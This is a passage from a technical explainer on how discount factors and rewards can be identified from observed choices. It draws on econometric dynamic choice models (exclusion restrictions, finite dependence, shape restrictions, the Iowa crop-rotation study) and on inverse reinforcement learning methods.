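Adding a few lines of code to any program that describes what a person does turns it into any of these three explanations, so all three are close to the shortest possible. The explanation in which the person takes the highest immediate reward is Manski's static model, with δ = 0. A program that searches for short explanations could therefore return a model in which people never care about the future.

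Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that favoring the simplest explanation of behavior can't reliably distinguish a preference from its opposite. If the sign of every reward is reversed, and the procedure that turns rewards into choices treats each reward as its negative, the behavior stays the same and the description is only slightly longer. For example, someone who skips exercise might dislike being fit and be good at getting what they want, or might want to be fit and be as bad as possible at achieving it.

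They also conjecture that an explanation people would find reasonable is much longer than the odd ones, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so a reasonable explanation has to contain information that is not in the behavior.

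One objection is that the same argument would undermine physics. Someone could explain the history of the universe with initial conditions that list everything that ever happens and laws that do nothing, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature. But physicists have good reason to think there are laws to find, and it is much less clear that a person's brain contains a reward function separate from how the person decides.

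One can also object to the conjecture. Any explanation of human behavior, reasonable or not, would be long because the behavior is complicated. If people's actions really come from preferences and a biased way of pursuing them, the shortest description of the behavior may include both, and the odd explanations would then be slightly longer than the true one. This is a fair reason to doubt the conjecture, but it doesn't make simplicity a reliable way to find the true explanation. The true explanation would be shorter by only a few lines of code, and a different programming language could reverse the order.

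For Erin and Felix, the dispute makes little difference. The analyst already knows the behavioral model, and the two explanations differ only in two numbers. Rewards of −1.5 with δ = 0.5 are no simpler than rewards of −2.3 with δ = 0.9.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs "normative assumptions" about what people plausibly want and what counts as roughly rational. They infer that people must share such assumptions because they often agree about each other's preferences. An analyst who assumed that the course has an immediate reward of about −1.5 for most people would conclude that δ is about 0.5, but could not have derived that assumption from the behavior alone.

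### Why more data of the same kind does not help

The theorems above assume exact choice probabilities, so collecting more observations of the same decisions doesn't help. Recording more kinds of decisions in the same setting doesn't help either. A new option adds one unknown reward and one new frequency in each state, which leaves the shortfall at n + 1. A new state adds k unknown rewards but only k − 1 frequencies, so the shortfall grows by one.

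Following people for longer has the same problem if their rewards can change from year to year, because each new year adds its own unknown rewards. Observing the last decision is not enough either, even though nothing comes after it. In the example of Erin and Felix, the analyst saw the last decision and used it to work out that investing raises next year's value by 2, but the immediate reward of investing this year could still vary with δ. Magnac and Thesmar find that neither a known final date nor an option that ends all further choices, such as permanent retirement, solves the problem. A final date becomes informative if the analyst also assumes that rewards are the same in the last year as in earlier ones.

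Observing more people doesn't help if they are all alike and face the same situation. If they differ in ways the analyst can't see, the problem gets worse. Magnac and Thesmar show that, with two hidden types of people, the analyst can assume almost any behavior for one type and still match the overall frequency of each choice.

Data from a different setting can help if the analyst knows how people decide and knows that their rewards stay the same. For instance, Cao and colleagues prove that the choices of two agents with the same rewards but sufficiently different known discount factors or transition probabilities determine those rewards up to a constant. If the analyst does not know how people decide, data from other settings may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that observing someone in many environments does not remove the ambiguity, because a decision procedure that ignores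 rewards can reproduce the person's behavior in all of them.

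## Using a factor that changes the future but not the present

A different setting can reveal δ if it changes what an action leads to without changing the action's immediate reward. Suppose that, before deciding in some repetitions of their two-year problem, Erin and Felix learn that skilled workers who have taken the training course will get a tax credit next year. The course is as unpleasant as before, but it now leads to a better outcome.

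Next year's choices show how much the credit raises the value of having taken the course. People who took the course stay in their current job 10 percent of the time without the credit and 3.7 percent of the time with the credit. The value of reaching next year with the course is minus the logarithm of that probability, so it rises from 2.30 to 3.30. The value without the course stays at 0.30. The course therefore raises next year's value by 3 instead of 2.

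| | Erin | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| Invests without the credit | 38% (log odds −0.5) | 38% (log odds −0.5) |
| Invests with the credit | 50% (log odds 0.0) | 60% (log odds 0.4) |
| Change in log odds | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Change in the course's future benefit | 1 | 1 |
| δ, the ratio of the two changes | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Once we know δ, we can calculate the immediate reward of the course from the original log odds. It is −0.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −1.5 for Erin and −0.5 − 0.9 × 2 = −2.3 for Felix.

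All of this depends on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that the credit doesn't affect the immediate reward of the course. Applied economists relied on such assumptions long before anyone worked out what they imply. Abbring and Daljord mention Lee's study of video game consoles, in which he assumed that the expected quality of future games affects the value of owning a console later but not the reward of buying one today. De Groote and Verboven made a similar argument about solar panel subsidies that change a household's later costs but not the price of installation.

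The general procedure has five steps:

1. Find two situations in which an action has the same immediate reward but different consequences.
2. Estimate how often people take each action in each state, and how likely each state is to follow each action.
3. Subtract the log odds of the action in one situation from the log odds in the other. The unknown reward cancels, which leaves an equation, called a moment condition, with δ as its only unknown.
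4. Find every δ from 0 up to 1 that solves the equation.
5. For each solution, compute the one reward function that fits the choices.

If δ is estimated before the rewards, the estimate doesn't depend on an assumed formula for the rewards. Many studies instead assume such a formula and estimate everything at once. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) notes that even applications using an exclusion restriction do this, so a reader can't tell how much of the estimate of δ comes from the exclusion.

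### The moment condition when decisions continue

Erin and Felix stop deciding after two years, so δ multiplies a number the analyst already knows. When a person keeps making decisions, next period's value also depends on δ. Abbring and Daljord solve this by working out what would happen if the person kept taking the reference action.

As before, the reward of the reference action is 0 in every state. Let m(s) be −log P(reference | s), which measures how much the person gains in state s from being free to choose something else this period. The value of a state is then m(s) plus δ times the average value of the states that follow the reference action. Replacing each of those values in the same way, again and again, gives

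V(s) = m(s) + δ × m₁(s) + δ² × m₂(s) + …

where m₁(s) is the average of m after taking the reference action once from state s, m₂(s) the average after taking it twice, and so on. The choice and transition probabilities determine all of these averages.

For any other action a,

log odds of a in s = r(s, a) + δ × (average V after a − average V after the reference action)

If r(s, a) is the same in two situations, subtracting one equation from the other gives the moment condition:

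difference in log odds = δ × (D₀ + δD₁ + δ²D₂ + …)

Here D₀ is the difference between the two situations in how much the action raises next period's m. D₁ and D₂ are the same difference one and two periods later, assuming the person takes the reference action in between. In the tax credit example, D₀ is 1 and the other terms are 0, because nothing happens after next year.

Two of Abbring and Daljord's examples show how much the later terms matter. One is a simplified model of women's decisions about whether to work. A woman is a novice, a learner or a seasoned worker. If she works, she moves up a level with probability 0.75, and if she stays home, she drops a level with probability 0.5. Working has a reward of −0.5 for novices and learners and 0.5 for seasoned workers, and δ is 0.8. Novices work 44 percent of the time and learners 56 percent. Learners work more because they are one step from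 the higher reward and have experience to lose. If an analyst sees only the choices and transitions, and assumes that working has the same reward for novices and learners, the moment condition has a single solution, 0.80, which is the true value of δ.

The other example has three unnamed states and two actions. The person takes one of the actions 50 percent of the time in one state and 49 percent of the time in another, and that action's reward is the same in both states. This time, two values of δ solve the equation.

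| | Work example | Example with two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in log odds | 0.492 | 0.040 |
| D₀ | 0.247 | 0.129 |
| D₁ | 0.215 | −0.026 |
| D₂ | 0.153 | −0.009 |
| D₃ | 0.100 | −0.010 |
| Values of δ that fit | 0.80 | 0.34 and 0.95 |

In the work example, being a learner is an advantage in every later period, so the right side of the equation keeps rising with δ and can equal 0.492 at no more than one value of δ. In the other example, the advantage lasts one period and then reverses. Someone with δ = 0.34 mostly ignores the reversal, so the total in parentheses is 0.119. Someone with δ = 0.95 takes the reversal into account, which reduces the total to 0.042. Both 0.34 × 0.119 and 0.95 × 0.042 round to 0.040, so the smaller δ offsets the larger total and the two people behave the same way. The immediate reward of the action is 0.08 if δ is 0.34 and 0.28 if δ is 0.95.

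The examples also differ in how much data it takes to estimate δ, even though the exclusion holds in both. Suppose the analyst records 10,000 choices in each of the two states being compared and knows everything else exactly. In the work example, a 95 percent confidence interval for δ runs from about 0.76 to 0.84. In the other example, the interval for the difference in log odds runs from about −0.02 to 0.10. Every δ between 0 and 1 predicts a difference in that range, so the sample would not narrow down δ at all.

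### How many answers to expect

Abbring and Daljord proved that the solutions are isolated points (Theorem 1), so the values of δ that fit the data never form a continuous range. There can be infinitely many solutions only if they get arbitrarily close to 1. Abbring and colleagues later proved that there are never more solutions than states. Hao and colleagues lowered the limit by one, because δ = 1 always solves the equation in its polynomial form but is not an allowed value. A three-state problem can therefore have at most two solutions, which is the number in the example above.

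The theorem requires either that the log odds differ between the two situations or that D₀ is not zero. The second condition, called the rank condition, means that the excluded factor must change how much the action improves the person's prospects next period. A factor that changes those prospects equally whatever the person does fails this condition.

Abbring and colleagues describe a case where a believable exclusion fails this requirement. In their model of margarine purchases, a household is loyal to the last brand it bought. The price of brand B does not affect the reward of buying brand A today, but it helps predict future prices. But a household already loyal to A will still be loyal to A next week whether it buys A or no margarine, and its choice doesn't affect prices. Buying A instead of nothing therefore doesn't change the household's future, so its response to the price of B can't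 be used to learn δ. Comparing these two choices is useful only for households loyal to another brand. Similarly, a firm that can enter and leave a market for free has no reason to look ahead, so its entry decisions don't reveal how it discounts.

The rank condition does not guarantee a single answer, since it holds in the example that has two answers. It isn't always necessary for a single answer either. Abbring and Daljord construct a case in which D₀ is zero but the later terms are positive, and only δ = 0.90 fits.

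When the log odds do not differ, δ = 0 always fits, because a person who ignores the future would not respond to the excluded factor. A positive δ also fits if it makes the terms in parentheses add up to zero, so the analyst has to check for other solutions before concluding that the person is shortsighted.

### An easier equation with a less believable assumption

In 2002, Magnac and Thesmar proposed a different exclusion restriction that always gives a single answer when the rank condition holds. They assume that an action has the same "current value" in two situations, instead of the same immediate reward. The current value, which Erin's choices determined earlier, is the value of taking the action now and the reference action next period, compared with taking the reference action both times. In both cases, the person chooses freely in any later periods.

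If the current values are equal, everything after D₀ cancels along with the immediate reward, and the moment condition becomes

difference in log odds = δ × D₀

This is Magnac and Thesmar's Proposition 4, and solving it takes one division. In the example with two answers, that division gives 0.040/0.129 = 0.31, which is close to one of the answers but equal to neither.

It is hard to know when two current values are equal. An analyst can often argue that two situations have the same price or require the same effort today. But the current value also includes what the person expects after next period, which a factor that changes the future will usually change too. In the work example, the reward of working is −0.5 for both novices and learners, but the current value is −0.40 for novices and −0.11 for learners. A learner who works now and stays home next year is still likely to be better placed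 than one who stays home in both years. An analyst who wrongly assumed equal current values would get δ = 0.492/0.247, or about 2, which is impossible in this model.

Applied studies sometimes confuse the two assumptions. Abbring and Daljord quote a housing study by Bayer and colleagues, who argued that a neighborhood's past amenities help predict its future ones but do not affect the reward of living there now. Bayer and colleagues cited Magnac and Thesmar to support the claim that such a variable identifies the model. But their assumption concerns the immediate reward, so the more complicated equation applies and several values of δ may fit. When a study cites Magnac and Thesmar to support an estimate, readers can check for this confusion by looking at which quantity the study holds fixed.

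### When the past stops mattering

The two assumptions coincide when taking the reference action once erases the effect of the earlier choice. The standard example is John Rust's study of how Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses, decided when to replace their engines. Replacing an engine resets its mileage to zero. If replacement is the reference action, D₁ and all later terms are zero, so δ equals the difference in log odds divided by D₀.

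Economists call this property finite dependence. More generally, suppose that after either choice, taking the reference action ρ times in a row leads to the same distribution of states. Then D_ρ and every later term are zero, and the moment condition becomes a polynomial of degree ρ, which has at most ρ solutions (Abbring and Daljord, Theorem 2). For example, if workers lost all their experience after two years at home, at most two values of δ could fit.

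The same simplification applies to stopping problems, in which one action ends all further decisions, as when a firm closes for good. Combined with an exclusion restriction, such an action guarantees a single answer for δ if the rank condition holds, but it does not identify δ by itself. Daljord, Nekipelov and Park (2019) show that analysts can then estimate δ by a simple linear regression, without estimating the rewards.

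### Using a known last period

Time can be the excluded factor. If a problem has a known end, the same action has fewer future consequences as the end approaches. An analyst who assumes that the action's immediate reward stays the same can attribute any change in behavior to the shorter time remaining.

Suppose Erin and Felix could also take the course in the final year, when it can no longer affect their future. Erin then chooses it 22 percent as often as her current job, and Felix 10 percent as often. The logarithms of these ratios, −1.5 and −2.3, are therefore the course's immediate rewards. A year earlier, the log odds were −0.5 for both, and the course raised the next year's value by 2. So δ is (−0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 0.5 for Erin and (−0.5 + 2.3)/2 = 0.9 for Felix.

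For longer problems, Abbring and Daljord's Theorem 3 shows that at most n values of δ fit if the earlier of the two periods being compared is n periods before the last. Comparing the last two periods gives a single value of δ, but comparing the last period with one ten periods earlier could give up to ten.

The analyst normally has to observe the last period, but finite dependence can remove this requirement. Bajari, Chu and colleagues (2016) showed that stable rewards are enough to identify δ in stopping problems with an end date. Daljord and colleagues, commenting on that paper, point out that three consecutive periods of data are enough, even if the last period is years away. Comparing dates doesn't help in a problem without an end, because if rewards are stable and the future always looks the same, a person in a given state behaves the same way at every date.

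Whether rewards stay stable near the end depends on the case. Stability is a reasonable assumption for a customer choosing a phone plan in the last months of a contract. It is less reasonable for workers close to retirement, who may find the same job more tiring than they did ten years earlier. It is also doubtful for the final-year course, since Erin might enjoy studying less when she knows it won't help her later.

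### Judging whether an exclusion is believable

One way to judge an exclusion is to imagine a person with δ = 0, who gives the future no weight. If the exclusion holds, this person would behave the same way in both situations, because only the future differs. Any reason to expect their behavior to differ casts doubt on the exclusion.

Abbring and Daljord discuss a study of Medicare drug insurance by Finkelstein and colleagues. Patients in the study pay 25 percent of their drug costs while their total for the year is between $275 and $2,510, then the full price until it reaches $5,726. A $50 prescription costs $12.50 today whether the patient's total so far is $1,500 or $2,400. But if the patient is sure to end the year in the full-price range, the prescription also uses up $50 of the spending charged at 25 percent, which adds $37.50 to later costs. A patient near the threshold therefore has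 a reason to buy less if they look ahead, but not if δ = 0.

Abbring and Daljord consider this exclusion plausible, and the price schedule supports it. But patients with a total of $2,400 in October are probably sicker than those with $1,500. If the drug helps them more, they would fill more prescriptions even with δ = 0, which would hide some of their restraint and make them look more impatient than they are. Comparing patients with the same diagnosis would help, as would following one patient through the year if the patient's health stays the same.

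Rossi studied a gasoline reward program in which customers earn points with each purchase and exchange them for gifts at certain thresholds. Customers buy more often as they approach a threshold. Rossi assumes that, at a given price, the immediate reward of buying gasoline does not depend on the number of points. This is plausible for the gasoline itself but less plausible for the customers, because people who drive a lot collect points faster and so reach high totals sooner. These drivers would buy more often near a threshold even if they ignored the gift, which would make customers look more patient than they are. Some customers may also enjoy getting close to a gift, and that pleasure is part of the immediate reward.

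The bus example does worse on this test. Mileage is the only state Rust observed, so the exclusion requires running a bus to cost the same at two different mileages. Even a manager with δ = 0 would replace an old engine sooner if it broke down more often. The assumption would be reasonable only if the analyst knew of a range of mileages over which running costs are flat. Abbring and Daljord call it questionable in this example.

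The Medicare and gasoline exclusions are plausible but may leave several possible values of δ, while the bus exclusion gives one value but is hard to defend. An analyst who has to choose should prefer a plausible exclusion, because a short list that contains the true δ is more useful than a single wrong value.

### Combining several exclusions

An excluded factor that takes many values provides many comparisons. In the gasoline program, each pair of point totals below the threshold gives an equation (a moment condition), and so does each price. If the exclusions hold, the true δ solves all of these equations, while the false solutions usually differ from one equation to the next.

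In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, one comparison fits δ = 0.17 and δ = 0.90, and another fits 0.07 and 0.90. Only 0.90 fits both. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that two exclusions almost always leave only one value of δ.

Even if the conjecture is true, it assumes that the choice probabilities are known exactly. Abbring and Daljord repeat the example with errors in these probabilities that are too small to show at two decimal places. The errors change one difference in log odds from 0.0019 to 0.0050. Discount factors of 0.16 and 0.91 now fit one comparison, and 0.25 and 0.68 fit the other, so no value fits both. The closest match is at the low end, far from the true value of 0.90. Reducing the standard error of the log odds difference to 0.003 would require more than 900,000 observed choices in each of the two states.

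They recommend reporting every δ that comes close to solving the equations. In this example, those values fall in two ranges, 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.79 to 0.91. An analyst can then compute the rewards and predictions for each range. If both lead to the same advice, the remaining uncertainty about δ doesn't matter. A study that reports only the best-fitting value would leave out the other range, so a reader should look for a plot of how well each δ fits.

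### When the data contradict the assumption

Without an exclusion, the model can fit any choices. With one, it can't, so the data can sometimes show that the exclusion is false.

In the monthly exercise problem, the person exercises in 45 percent of unfit months and 60 percent of fit months. Suppose an analyst sets the reward of skipping to 0 in both states and assumes that the reward of exercising is also the same in both, though not necessarily 0. Then being fit makes no difference to the person now or later, so the model predicts equally frequent exercise in both states. No δ can explain the observed gap, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

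In larger problems, the data contradict an exclusion when the response is too big. In the example with two answers, the right side of the moment condition never exceeds about 0.07, whatever δ is. Abbring and Daljord change the probability in the second state from 49 to 48 percent, which raises the difference in log odds to 0.08, so no δ fits any longer. Magnac and Thesmar's assumption fits the altered data with δ = 0.72. So data can sometimes favor one kind of exclusion over the other, though an assumption that fits the data may still be false.

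To run this check, the analyst must let the estimate of δ fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A program restricted to that range will return something like 0.99 when the best fit is 1.6, which hides the warning sign. With real data, the analyst must also check whether sampling error could explain an impossible value.

### Errors that the data do not reveal

A false exclusion can also give a plausible δ. In the tax credit example, the estimate is the change in log odds divided by the change in the course's future benefit, so anything else that affects either change will bias it. The table shows three ways this could happen.

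| What goes wrong | True δ | Estimated δ |
|---|---|---|
| Looking forward to the credit makes the course more pleasant for Erin, which adds 0.2 to its immediate reward | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Felix expects only half of the benefit that the credit will bring | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| The analyst compares people like Erin in two regions, and those offered the credit dislike the course less, by 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

All three estimates are between 0 and 1, so none of them would make the analyst suspicious.

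Anticipation is hard to rule out because it comes from the same future event that the analyst uses to measure discounting. It matters less when the future change is dull, such as a small adjustment to a tax rate, than when it is a holiday or a medical procedure. If the action leads to something unpleasant, dread has the same effect, because it makes the person avoid the action more and so look more patient.

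The usual method assumes that people know the true transition probabilities. Magnac and Thesmar point out that, when time is one of the states, this includes knowing about future shocks to the whole economy. A patient who has never heard of the $2,510 threshold will not hold back near it, and the analyst will conclude that the patient does not care about the future. People may also expect a change before it is announced. If Felix had already guessed that a credit was coming, the announcement would change his expectations by less than the analyst thinks, and his estimated δ would again be too low. Analysts can address both problems by asking people what they expect and using their answers instead of the true probabilities, as long as the answers are accurate.

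Randomly choosing who gets the credit would remove the difference between regions, but not differences that build up afterward. People who enjoy courses take more of them, so after a few years those with a lot of training are mostly people who enjoy it. Magnac and Thesmar show that this kind of sorting occurs even if the hidden types are equally common in every state at the start. Abbring and colleagues suggest checking whether earlier choices help predict what people do now, even among people in the same state. If they do, the analyst has probably missed some lasting differences. Hao and colleagues deal with such differences in data on Iowa farmland by sorting fields into types based on how farmers rotate crops, then estimating δ separately for each type.

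Assuming the wrong reward for the reference action causes a different problem. If the course makes Erin's current job less enjoyable, as in the earlier example, the credit still raises the course's future benefit by 1, so the estimate of δ is still 0.5. Only the estimated reward of the course is wrong. In longer problems, a wrong reference reward generally distorts the estimate of δ too. Abbring and Daljord show that this doesn't happen if the true reference reward is the same in every state, even if that reward is unknown.

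The estimate also depends on the shape of the discount function. If Erin is present-biased, the 0.5 is an estimate of βδ, because the credit affects only rewards one period away.

The equations use the assumed distribution of taste shocks to turn choice frequencies into values. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Norets and Tang that if this distribution could be almost anything, every δ between 0 and 1 fits in models that rely on a formula for the rewards instead of an exclusion. *Identification of discrete choice dynamic programming models with nonparametric distribution of unobservables* uses exclusion restrictions to recover the model without assuming a particular distribution, even when the last period is missing from the data. Most applied work keeps the logit form, so it is worth checking whether the estimate of δ changes much under another distribution.

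## Using limits on the reward, several settings or several people

An analyst who cannot find a believable exclusion restriction may still know something weaker about the rewards, such as that a longer course is no more pleasant than a shorter one. Such knowledge can narrow down δ, as can data from other settings or other people. Each approach depends on its own assumption about rewards.

### Limits on the shape of the reward

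Suppose that, in some repetitions of Erin and Felix's two-year problem, the only course offered is an advanced one that lasts 1.5 times as long as the ordinary course. Next year's choices show that it raises next year's value by 4, compared with 2 for the ordinary course. Erin takes the advanced course 44 percent of the time (log odds −0.25) and Felix takes it 54 percent of the time (log odds 0.15). When the ordinary course is offered instead, both still take it 38 percent of the time.

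For any δ, the immediate reward of the ordinary course is −0.5 − 2δ for both people. The immediate reward of the advanced course is −0.25 − 4δ for Erin and 0.15 − 4δ for Felix. An assumption about how the rewards of the two courses compare is therefore a condition on δ.

| Assumption | Erin | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity: the longer course is no more pleasant | δ ≥ 0.125 | δ ≥ 0.325 |
| Concavity: each extra day is at least as unpleasant as the one before | δ ≥ 0.5 | δ ≥ 0.9 |
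| Homogeneity: the unpleasantness is proportional to the length | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |

Monotonicity gives a lower bound because both people take the longer course more often, and someone who ignored the future would do that only if they enjoyed the extra days.

Hao and colleagues work out the general case for decisions that continue indefinitely. Monotonicity and concavity are linear inequalities in the rewards, and homogeneity of a known degree is a linear equation. In a problem with n states, n suitable equations determine the rewards for each δ. Each further equation becomes a polynomial equation in δ of degree at most n, and each inequality becomes a polynomial inequality. As with an exclusion restriction, equations leave at most n − 1 possible values of δ, while inequalities leave one or more intervals.

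The usual approach gets its first n equations by fixing the reward of a reference action in every state. Hao and colleagues show that other equations can replace these, and that δ can sometimes be identified even when the rewards are not. In one of their simulations, a firm decides each period whether to be active in a market, and receives an unknown resale value for its equipment when it leaves. Most studies would set that value to zero. Hao and colleagues instead assume that the analyst knows the firm's operating profit, and that the firm's costs and the resale value do not depend on demand. They set the payoff to zero only for a firm that stays out two periods in a row. These assumptions identify δ as 0.95, its true value, but leave the costs and the resale value undetermined. If the fixed and entry costs are also proportional to a known cost index, all the payoffs are identified.

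In this simulation, the exclusions identify δ, so the shape restriction only helps to recover the payoffs. In a second simulated market, where the payoff of being inactive is fixed at zero, shape restrictions themselves identify δ. Homogeneity alone gives the true value of 0.95, and a set of inequalities narrows δ to between 0.939 and 0.972.

### Corn and soybeans in Iowa

Hao and colleagues apply monotonicity to farmers' crop choices in Story County, Iowa. Planting corn two years in a row brings in revenue now but depletes the soil, while planting soybeans is an investment because it adds nitrogen that helps the next crop. They use satellite records of 583,390 small plots from 2012 to 2023, and classify each year's market for corn as low, medium or high using an index of crop and fertilizer prices.

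Hao and colleagues sort the fields into three types. Rotators (half of the fields) almost never plant corn after corn, partial rotators (a third) do so about 40 percent of the time, and corn-heavy fields do so 66 to 83 percent of the time. In this application, they fix the reward of planting soybeans at zero. Their shape restriction requires planting corn after corn to be at least as rewarding in a better corn market as in a worse one.

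For partial rotators, this restriction holds only if δ is between 0.681 and 0.848, that is, if they discount next year by 15 to 32 percent. The table shows where the bounds come from. Planting corn again makes the field less valuable next year, and the choice frequencies determine the size of this loss. The immediate reward of corn after corn is its log odds plus δ times the expected loss.

| Partial rotators | Low market | Medium market | High market |
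|---|---|---|---|
| Plant corn after corn | 38.5% | 43.1% | 41.6% |
| Expected loss in next year's value | 3.77 | 3.55 | 3.64 |
| Implied reward if δ = 0.5 | 1.418 | 1.498 | 1.479 |
| Implied reward if δ = 0.75 | 2.362 | 2.386 | 2.388 |
| Implied reward if δ = 0.95 | 3.116 | 3.096 | 3.116 |

The reward falls from the medium to the high market at δ = 0.5, and from the low to the medium market at δ = 0.95. δ = 0.75 is the only value at which it never falls, and there it rises by 0.002 from the medium to the high market.

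Such small differences make the bounds fragile. Recomputing them from the published probabilities, which are rounded to three decimal places, gives bounds of about 0.72 and 0.86. Two simpler ways of grouping the fields remove the lower bound, giving ranges of 0 to 0.954 and 0 to 0.771. When Hao and colleagues leave out a statistical adjustment to the estimated market transitions, the range becomes 0.459 to 0.629, which doesn't overlap with the main result. Having many plots helps little, because every plot faces the same market and the transitions are estimated from only 16 pairs of years. The published bounds also don't account for sampling error.

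No δ satisfies the restriction for rotators. Hao and colleagues conclude that monotonicity fails for this type, rather than that these farmers discount unusually. That conclusion is reasonable, but it weakens the result for partial rotators, which relies on the same price index and assumption. The study is better evidence that a shape restriction can be informative than that Iowa farmers have a δ of about 0.75.

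### What a formula for the reward assumes

Many studies assume a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of a few known features. With ten states and two actions, there are 20 rewards. If three weights determine all of them, the formula imposes 17 equations on the rewards, and only 11 are needed to fill the gap described earlier. According to Hao and colleagues, a 2018 paper by Komarova and coauthors shows that in this case δ can be identified even if some of the weights are not, and that setting those weights to arbitrary values does not affect δ. Predictions that depend on those weights can still be wrong.

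A formula for the reward can identify δ even without a factor that the analyst would defend as an exclusion. The result then depends on details of the formula that perhaps nobody has checked. In the course example, homogeneity amounts to a formula that multiplies the length of the course by a single weight. Suppose Erin dislikes the application process (−0.5) as well as the ordinary course (−1). The total for the ordinary course is still −1.5, but the advanced course now has a reward of −2 instead of −2.25, so she takes it 50 percent of the time. The formula then gives δ = 0.75 when the true value is 0.5. Monotonicity gives δ ≥ 0.25, which is less precise but correct.

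The estimate of δ also depends on the assumed distribution of the taste shocks. Suppose the shocks cluster more closely around the middle than the usual distribution implies, so that Erin's original frequencies of 38 and 44 percent correspond to differences of −0.3 and −0.15 instead of −0.5 and −0.25. If next year's benefits are still 2 and 4, the proportional formula gives δ = 0.3 instead of 0.5. The 2014 result by Norets and Tang mentioned earlier stems from this weakness. Misjudging only the overall scale of the shocks would not change δ here, because the benefits would change in the same proportion as the differences.

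### Algorithms that fit rewards and discounting together

Some inverse reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the reward function and δ together. Such an algorithm can always return a value for δ, so a reader needs to check which assumption justifies choosing that value over others.

Giwa and Lee (2021), in *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, search for the δ and the feature weights that make the observed behavior most likely. They test the method on simulated agents with a known δ. In a grid of 25 squares, the estimate is usually within 0.02 of the true value when few squares have rewards and within 0.03 when many do. But they acknowledge that different combinations of parameters can make the behavior equally likely, and they suggest looking for sparse rewards, which are zero in most states. This strong assumption works in these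 tests because the simulated agents satisfy it, but a person's values may not be sparse.

In their likelihood formula, δ also affects how random later choices are. The formula makes the probability of a whole path proportional to the exponential of the path's discounted total reward. If each action's outcome is certain, the log odds of a choice made t steps into the path are then multiplied by δ^t. With δ = 0.8, a choice with log odds of 1 at the start has log odds of 0.33 if it comes up again five steps later. Someone who becomes careless toward the end of a task would therefore look impatient.

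Zheng (2023), in *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, corrects several errors in Giwa and Lee's formulation. The thesis also finds that the objective is neither concave nor convex, so a search can stop at a value of δ that is only locally optimal. Zheng applies the method to wild vervet monkeys choosing which feeding platform to visit. When foraging alone, the monkeys appear farsighted and value only their preferred food. When competing, they value food in much the same way, but their estimated discounting depends on their social rank. The model describes rewards by the type of food and the distance to it, and separating values from discounting depends largely on these two features. A low-ranking monkey may also rush because a rival could take the food. Zheng includes the rival's likely moves in the model, so the accuracy of the discounting estimate depends on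 how well those moves are predicted.

### Why the best-predicting horizon can be wrong

Another approach is to try several discount factors and keep the one that best predicts choices left out of the fitting. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) does this with simulated experts whose true δ is 0.99. They fit rewards to 80 percent of the observed choices under each of 20 discount factors, then count errors on the remaining 20 percent. In all four tasks, a δ below 0.99 gives the best predictions.

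They call this value the effective discount factor and explain it by overfitting. When δ is near 1, an error in one reward affects the value of many earlier actions. Their bound on the loss from using the learned reward has two terms. The term for errors in the reward contains 1/(1 − δ)², which is 100 at δ = 0.9 and 10,000 at δ = 0.99. The other term measures the loss from planning with too short a horizon and shrinks to zero as δ approaches the true value. The δ that best balances the two terms can therefore be well below the true value.

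The effective discount factor also changes with the amount of data. In these experiments, it starts high with very few observations, falls sharply, then gradually rises, while the expert's own δ stays at 0.99. The effective discount factor therefore can't be a measure of the expert's patience.

Xu and colleagues' theoretical explanation for why a low δ limits overfitting is doubtful. They argue that a low δ allows fewer patterns of optimal behavior, with only one at δ = 0, which is true for a given reward function. But the reward is unknown here, and Manski's static model can fit any behavior at δ = 0 with a suitable reward. The experiments do not depend on this argument, and they support choosing δ by prediction error when the goal is imitation. However, if a system then used the chosen δ to remove a person's discounting, it would be correcting for a feature of its data set.

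### Two settings with known discount factors

In one setting, many reward functions fit the same behavior, and they differ by potential shaping. A second setting can rule most of them out. Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues gives the condition for this. Take two settings with the same rewards and with known discount factors δ and δ′. They are value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − δ × (average of w over next states) = w′(s) − δ′ × (average of w′ over next states)

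can hold for every state and action only when w or w′ is the same in all states. Each side is a change to the rewards that leaves behavior unchanged in one of the settings. The condition therefore says that, apart from adding a constant, no change to the rewards leaves behavior the same in both. If it holds, the choices in the two settings determine the rewards up to a constant.

In the monthly exercise problem with δ known to be 0.9, suppose a better program raises the chance of being fit after exercising from 0.8 to 0.9. The person now exercises in 55 percent of unfit months instead of 45, and in 69 percent of fit months instead of 60. The log odds of exercising rise by 0.39 in both states. Of the four reward functions that fit the original behavior, only the one in which the person dislikes exercise but values being fit also fits the new behavior. Under that function, the reward for a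 month without exercise is 3.7 higher when the person is fit than when they are unfit.

A second setting can also be useless. If bad weather lowered the chance of being fit by 0.1 whether or not the person exercised, exercising would still add 0.5 to that chance. The person would therefore exercise exactly as often as before, and the two settings would not be value-distinguishing.

### When the discount factors are unknown

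If the discount factor δ is unknown, we can extend the earlier count to several settings and people. With n states and k actions, each setting supplies n(k − 1) choice frequencies for each person. The unknowns are one discount factor for each person and nk − 1 rewards, one fewer than nk because adding a constant to every reward never affects choices. The table gives these counts for a problem with ten states and two actions, assuming the rewards are the same in every row.

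| Data | Frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One person in one setting | 10 | 20 |
| One person in two settings | 20 | 20 |
| Two people in one setting | 20 | 21 |
| Three people in one setting | 30 | 22 |

Without further assumptions, a unique answer requires at least as many frequencies as unknowns, but even that many may not be enough, because some may repeat the same information. The exercise problem with two programs has four frequencies and four unknowns. But the better program must raise the log odds by the same amount in both states, so the fourth frequency follows from the other three. Changing δ from 0.9 to 0.5 and the extra value of a fit month from 3.7 to 7.2 leaves the predicted choices exactly the same under both programs.

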